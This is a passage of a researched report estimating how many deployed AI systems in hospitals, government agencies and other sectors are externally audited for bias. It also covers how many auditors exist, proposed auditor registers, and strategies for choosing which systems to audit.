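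Medical devices are easier to count, because a company needs permission to sell one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), published in June. By September the FDA's list had 1,614, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). But the list doesn't show how widely each device is used, if at all. It also omits administrative software and some software that advises doctors, because they fall outside the FDA's authority. Some authorised devices are missing too, because the FDA doesn't add those without a published summary until a later update, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*.

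There isn't even a list this good for employers and lenders. The California privacy agency's figure of 5,233 firms is only a forecast, and one firm may run many systems.

Hospitals are an exception, because they answer a yearly survey about AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from the 2025 results that 81% of non-federal acute care hospitals used AI, and that those hospitals used it for an average of 9.35 of the 16 purposes on the questionnaire. The survey received responses from 2,351 non-federal acute care hospitals, or 55% of them, so there are about 4,275 in total. Multiplying that total by 81% and by 9.35 gives roughly 32,000 uses of AI.

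That is a count of uses, not products. If 500 hospitals use the same model to predict sepsis, they add 500 to the count, while a hospital that uses three programs to read scans adds one.

### How many systems anyone tests

In 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of AI at the state agencies for ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. None of the four had periodically reviewed or audited its AI for accuracy and bias, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The prison agency's contract for software that monitors inmates' phone calls had no terms on reducing bias. The audit covered only four of about 100 agencies, not chosen at random, but the result isn't encouraging. In August 2026 New York City also still lacked procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, Smart Cities Dive reports.

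Federal agencies have to publish information about testing, monitoring and appeals for each high-impact use of AI. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. An agency may have done a test without describing it, so the Brookings finding is weaker evidence than the Comptroller's.

Hospitals report much more testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give these figures for hospitals that used predictive models:

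| Tested for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| A few or some models | 29% | 17% |
| At least some models | 73% | 74% |

A Health Affairs study of the 2023 survey became known for finding that only 44% of hospitals tested for bias, as the University of Minnesota summarised it. That figure matches the first row of the table, so it seems to mean that 44% tested most or all of their models. Another 29% tested some of their models.

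Even the higher figure is weak evidence about external audits. Hospitals reported whether they had evaluated their models, and the responsible bodies listed in the survey were mostly internal committees, department heads and executives. One person at each hospital answered, usually the head of IT, and nobody checked the tests. In 2024, 21% didn't know whether their hospital tested for bias. Only about half of the hospitals replied. The researchers weighted the results to compensate, but hospitals with something to report may still have been more likely to reply.

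Models that companies release to the public get more outside attention. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports by developers with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

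Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, so they found studies that covered each one, whereas a developer that ignored a subject scored 0. Their scores also measure detail rather than the quality of a test. Still, developers' reporting on bias has declined, and one interviewee at a company said bias was "not a priority right now" and blamed the political climate.

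Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly test popular American models, followed by Chinese ones. This leaves other models with little scrutiny, though the focus is sensible if the popular models affect the most people. Audits of whole systems, which combine a model with other software, are at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of these audits, classifies over 66% of them as concepts or proposals.

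### How many auditors there are

The best national count of auditors comes from the United Kingdom. DSIT, the government's technology department, found 524 firms that supplied AI assurance, a broad term for goods and services that help people judge whether AI is trustworthy. Of these, 84 specialised in it, up from 17 in an earlier count, according to Whittaker's *AI assurance*. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists 161 firms based in the UK. The three numbers reflect different definitions, and none is a count of firms that audit systems for bias.

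*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described AI audit practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. Even experienced auditors have audited few systems compared with the number in operation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician interviewed by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would make a thorough audit of a large developer very hard to staff.

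Public bodies have few people to review AI systems. New York City plans an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse its agencies' tools, assess their risks and handle complaints. City & State reports that the office has six budgeted positions, or about one for every 14 tools on the city's list. The office was due to open by June 2026, but by late summer the city had announced nothing further.

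National AI safety institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That budget would pay for about 96 audits at the price pymetrics paid. But these institutes study dangers from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, and have no mandate to test deployed systems for bias.

Appointing the EU's notified bodies faster wouldn't help much with hiring software, because the AI Act lets its providers assess themselves.

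### Registers and licences for auditors

The Transparency Coalition describes the three measures on AI auditors that California and Virginia passed in 2026:

- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for the organisations that verify AI systems.
- California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
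- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

A register would show how many auditors there are, which New York City doesn't know because it keeps no list. It could also exclude people who sign off on systems with little real auditing. But it wouldn't require anyone to buy an audit, and it may at first reduce the supply of auditors, since some small firms won't register. Its effects depend largely on how California defines an audit. A broad definition could also cover academics and journalists who test systems without permission, and they are the only auditors many companies ever face.

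*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of accreditation for auditors of the most advanced models. People without accreditation could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, under an accredited team, which would let newcomers learn. The paper also warns that the risk of being sued may keep auditors out of the field. The UK has so far preferred support to prohibition. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), it has set up a professional consortium, commissioned a skills framework and started an innovation fund.

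Galdon Clavell and Magaard doubt that a lack of auditors is the main problem. They argue that firms hire and train auditors when someone pays for audits, and that in most of Africa, Asia and Latin America nobody with influence over a system has to pay for one. They want development banks and foundations to make an independent audit a condition of funding. Both work for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would benefit from this requirement. Evidence from New York supports their argument for simple audits, since firms there sell one for $1,950 but few employers have published any. For audits that require reading source code or interviewing engineers, there is probably also a shortage of skilled people.

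### Calculating coverage

Audit coverage can be written as

coverage = audits per year / (systems × audits each system needs per year)

Latin America's public sector is one of the few places where someone has counted both the systems and the audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe five independent audits of deployed systems in the region over about ten years, or about 0.5 a year. Two were never published. If each of the 234 known algorithms needs one audit a year, only about 0.2% of the needed audits (0.5/234) are done.

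Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal, though not enough to make it high:

| Audits in ten years | Systems | Each system needs an audit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 234 | Every year | 0.2% |
| 5 | 234 | Every five years | 1.1% |
| 20 | 234 | Every year | 0.9% |
| 20 | 234 | Every five years | 4.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | Every year | 0.05% |

The rows with 20 audits allow for lighter assessments, such as the dozen or more that a Chilean university laboratory has published as case summaries. The last row allows for undocumented systems. The calculation is also rough because at least one of the five audits examined a system used in hospitals, which may not be among the 234, and researchers don't know how many of the 234 are still running.

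US hospitals have far more systems, but nobody has counted their external audits. We can still estimate how many auditors they would need if each of the 32,000 uses got one audit a year and each auditor worked 1,800 hours a year. At about 700 hours per audit, roughly what the pymetrics fee would buy at $150 an hour, the hospitals would need about 12,400 full-time auditors, nearly as many people as the UK's whole AI assurance industry employs (about 12,500). At 13 hours per audit, the time a $1,950 New York audit would buy at the same rate, they would need about 230.

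The United States could probably find enough people to calculate a few ratios for every hospital system if the hospitals had clean records ready, but not nearly enough to examine every system in depth.

### Choosing what to audit

The usual proposal is to audit the riskiest systems first. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that US agencies review their own AI, inspectors general and Congress's audit office check some of those reviews, and a central office focus on the systems with the greatest impact. The paper acknowledges that all of these bodies would need more technical staff. Agencies call 445 of the 3,611 systems on the federal list high-impact, so only those 445 would need close attention under this approach.

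Agencies decide for themselves which uses to label high-impact. A use counts only if the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, which creates the same loophole as New York City's definition of a hiring tool. Agencies decided that 110 uses that looked high-impact were not. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Some of these decisions may be right, but the label brings extra duties, which gives agencies a reason to avoid it. Someone other than the agency should assign the label, or at least check it.

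Auditing a vendor's product once for all its customers saves the most work when a few vendors dominate. About 42% of US hospitals, or 1,800, use AI to write messages to patients. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of these hospitals get it only from the company that supplies their electronic records. If ten companies supplied all of those hospitals, ten product audits would cover about 1,380 hospitals. Each of the remaining 410 would need its own audit, for a total of about 420 audits instead of 1,800.

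It works less well for software that reads medical images, where 73% of hospitals rely only on other sources, so there are probably more products to test. Half of the hospitals that use AI also have some AI that they built or adapted themselves, which no vendor's audit would cover.

A product can behave differently from one customer to the next. Hospitals have different patients and may set different thresholds, so a model that is fair on average may be unfair at a particular hospital. New York's pooled audits can miss such differences. The FDA's reviews of medical devices are also limited because they assess a product at one point in time, and a manufacturer with an approved plan can make certain later changes without a new application. A vendor audit is most useful if the auditor gets separate results for each customer and then visits a few customers whose results look unusual.

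Random sampling, unlike the other methods, can show how common bias is. Suppose a regulator draws 100 of the 3,611 federal entries at random and finds bias in 20. If the audits are accurate, the true share is probably between 12% and 28%. Auditing volunteers could not establish this, however many took part. Sampling may also deter carelessness. With 100 audits a year, each system would have a 2.8% chance of being audited in any one year, but about a 25% chance over ten years.

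A regulator can choose systems at random but select high-impact uses at a higher rate. It might audit 80 of the 445 high-impact uses and 20 of the 3,166 others, giving each high-impact use an 18% chance of selection and each other use a 0.6% chance. The 20 audits would help check whether agencies had labelled their uses correctly. If a tenth of the 3,166 were mislabelled, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

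However, a system that isn't on the list can't be selected for an audit. A regulator would have to look for missing systems, for instance by comparing the list with contract records, which is how the State Police's use of Dataminr was discovered. It would also need legal power to make private companies provide a list.

Automated testing could quickly increase the share of CV-screening systems that get audited if vendors had to provide test accounts. It would help less with a model that predicts sepsis from a hospital's own records, because someone has to obtain the data and find out what happened to the patients.

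### Whether most systems need an audit at all

One could argue that low coverage is no cause for concern because most AI systems don't need an external audit, and there is a good deal of support for this in the lists. New York State's list includes Google Translate, which one department uses to translate forms. New York City's includes a model that forecasts caseloads so that managers know where to send staff. Almost 88% of the federal uses are not labelled high-impact, and many handle back-office work. Auditing each of these would take money and skilled people away from audits of systems that decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed.

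A description doesn't always show which systems are harmless. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that seemingly routine internal tools, such as those that prioritise permit applications or flag cases for investigation, could reasonably count as affecting the public. Even hospital scheduling software can make poorer patients wait longer if it predicts that they will miss appointments and double-books their slots. A short screening by someone outside the organisation would catch some of these cases and cost much less than an audit.

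Coverage would also be low if the objection were right. If only one in ten of Latin America's 234 known algorithms needed a yearly audit, and every audit so far had gone to one of those, coverage would be about 2%.
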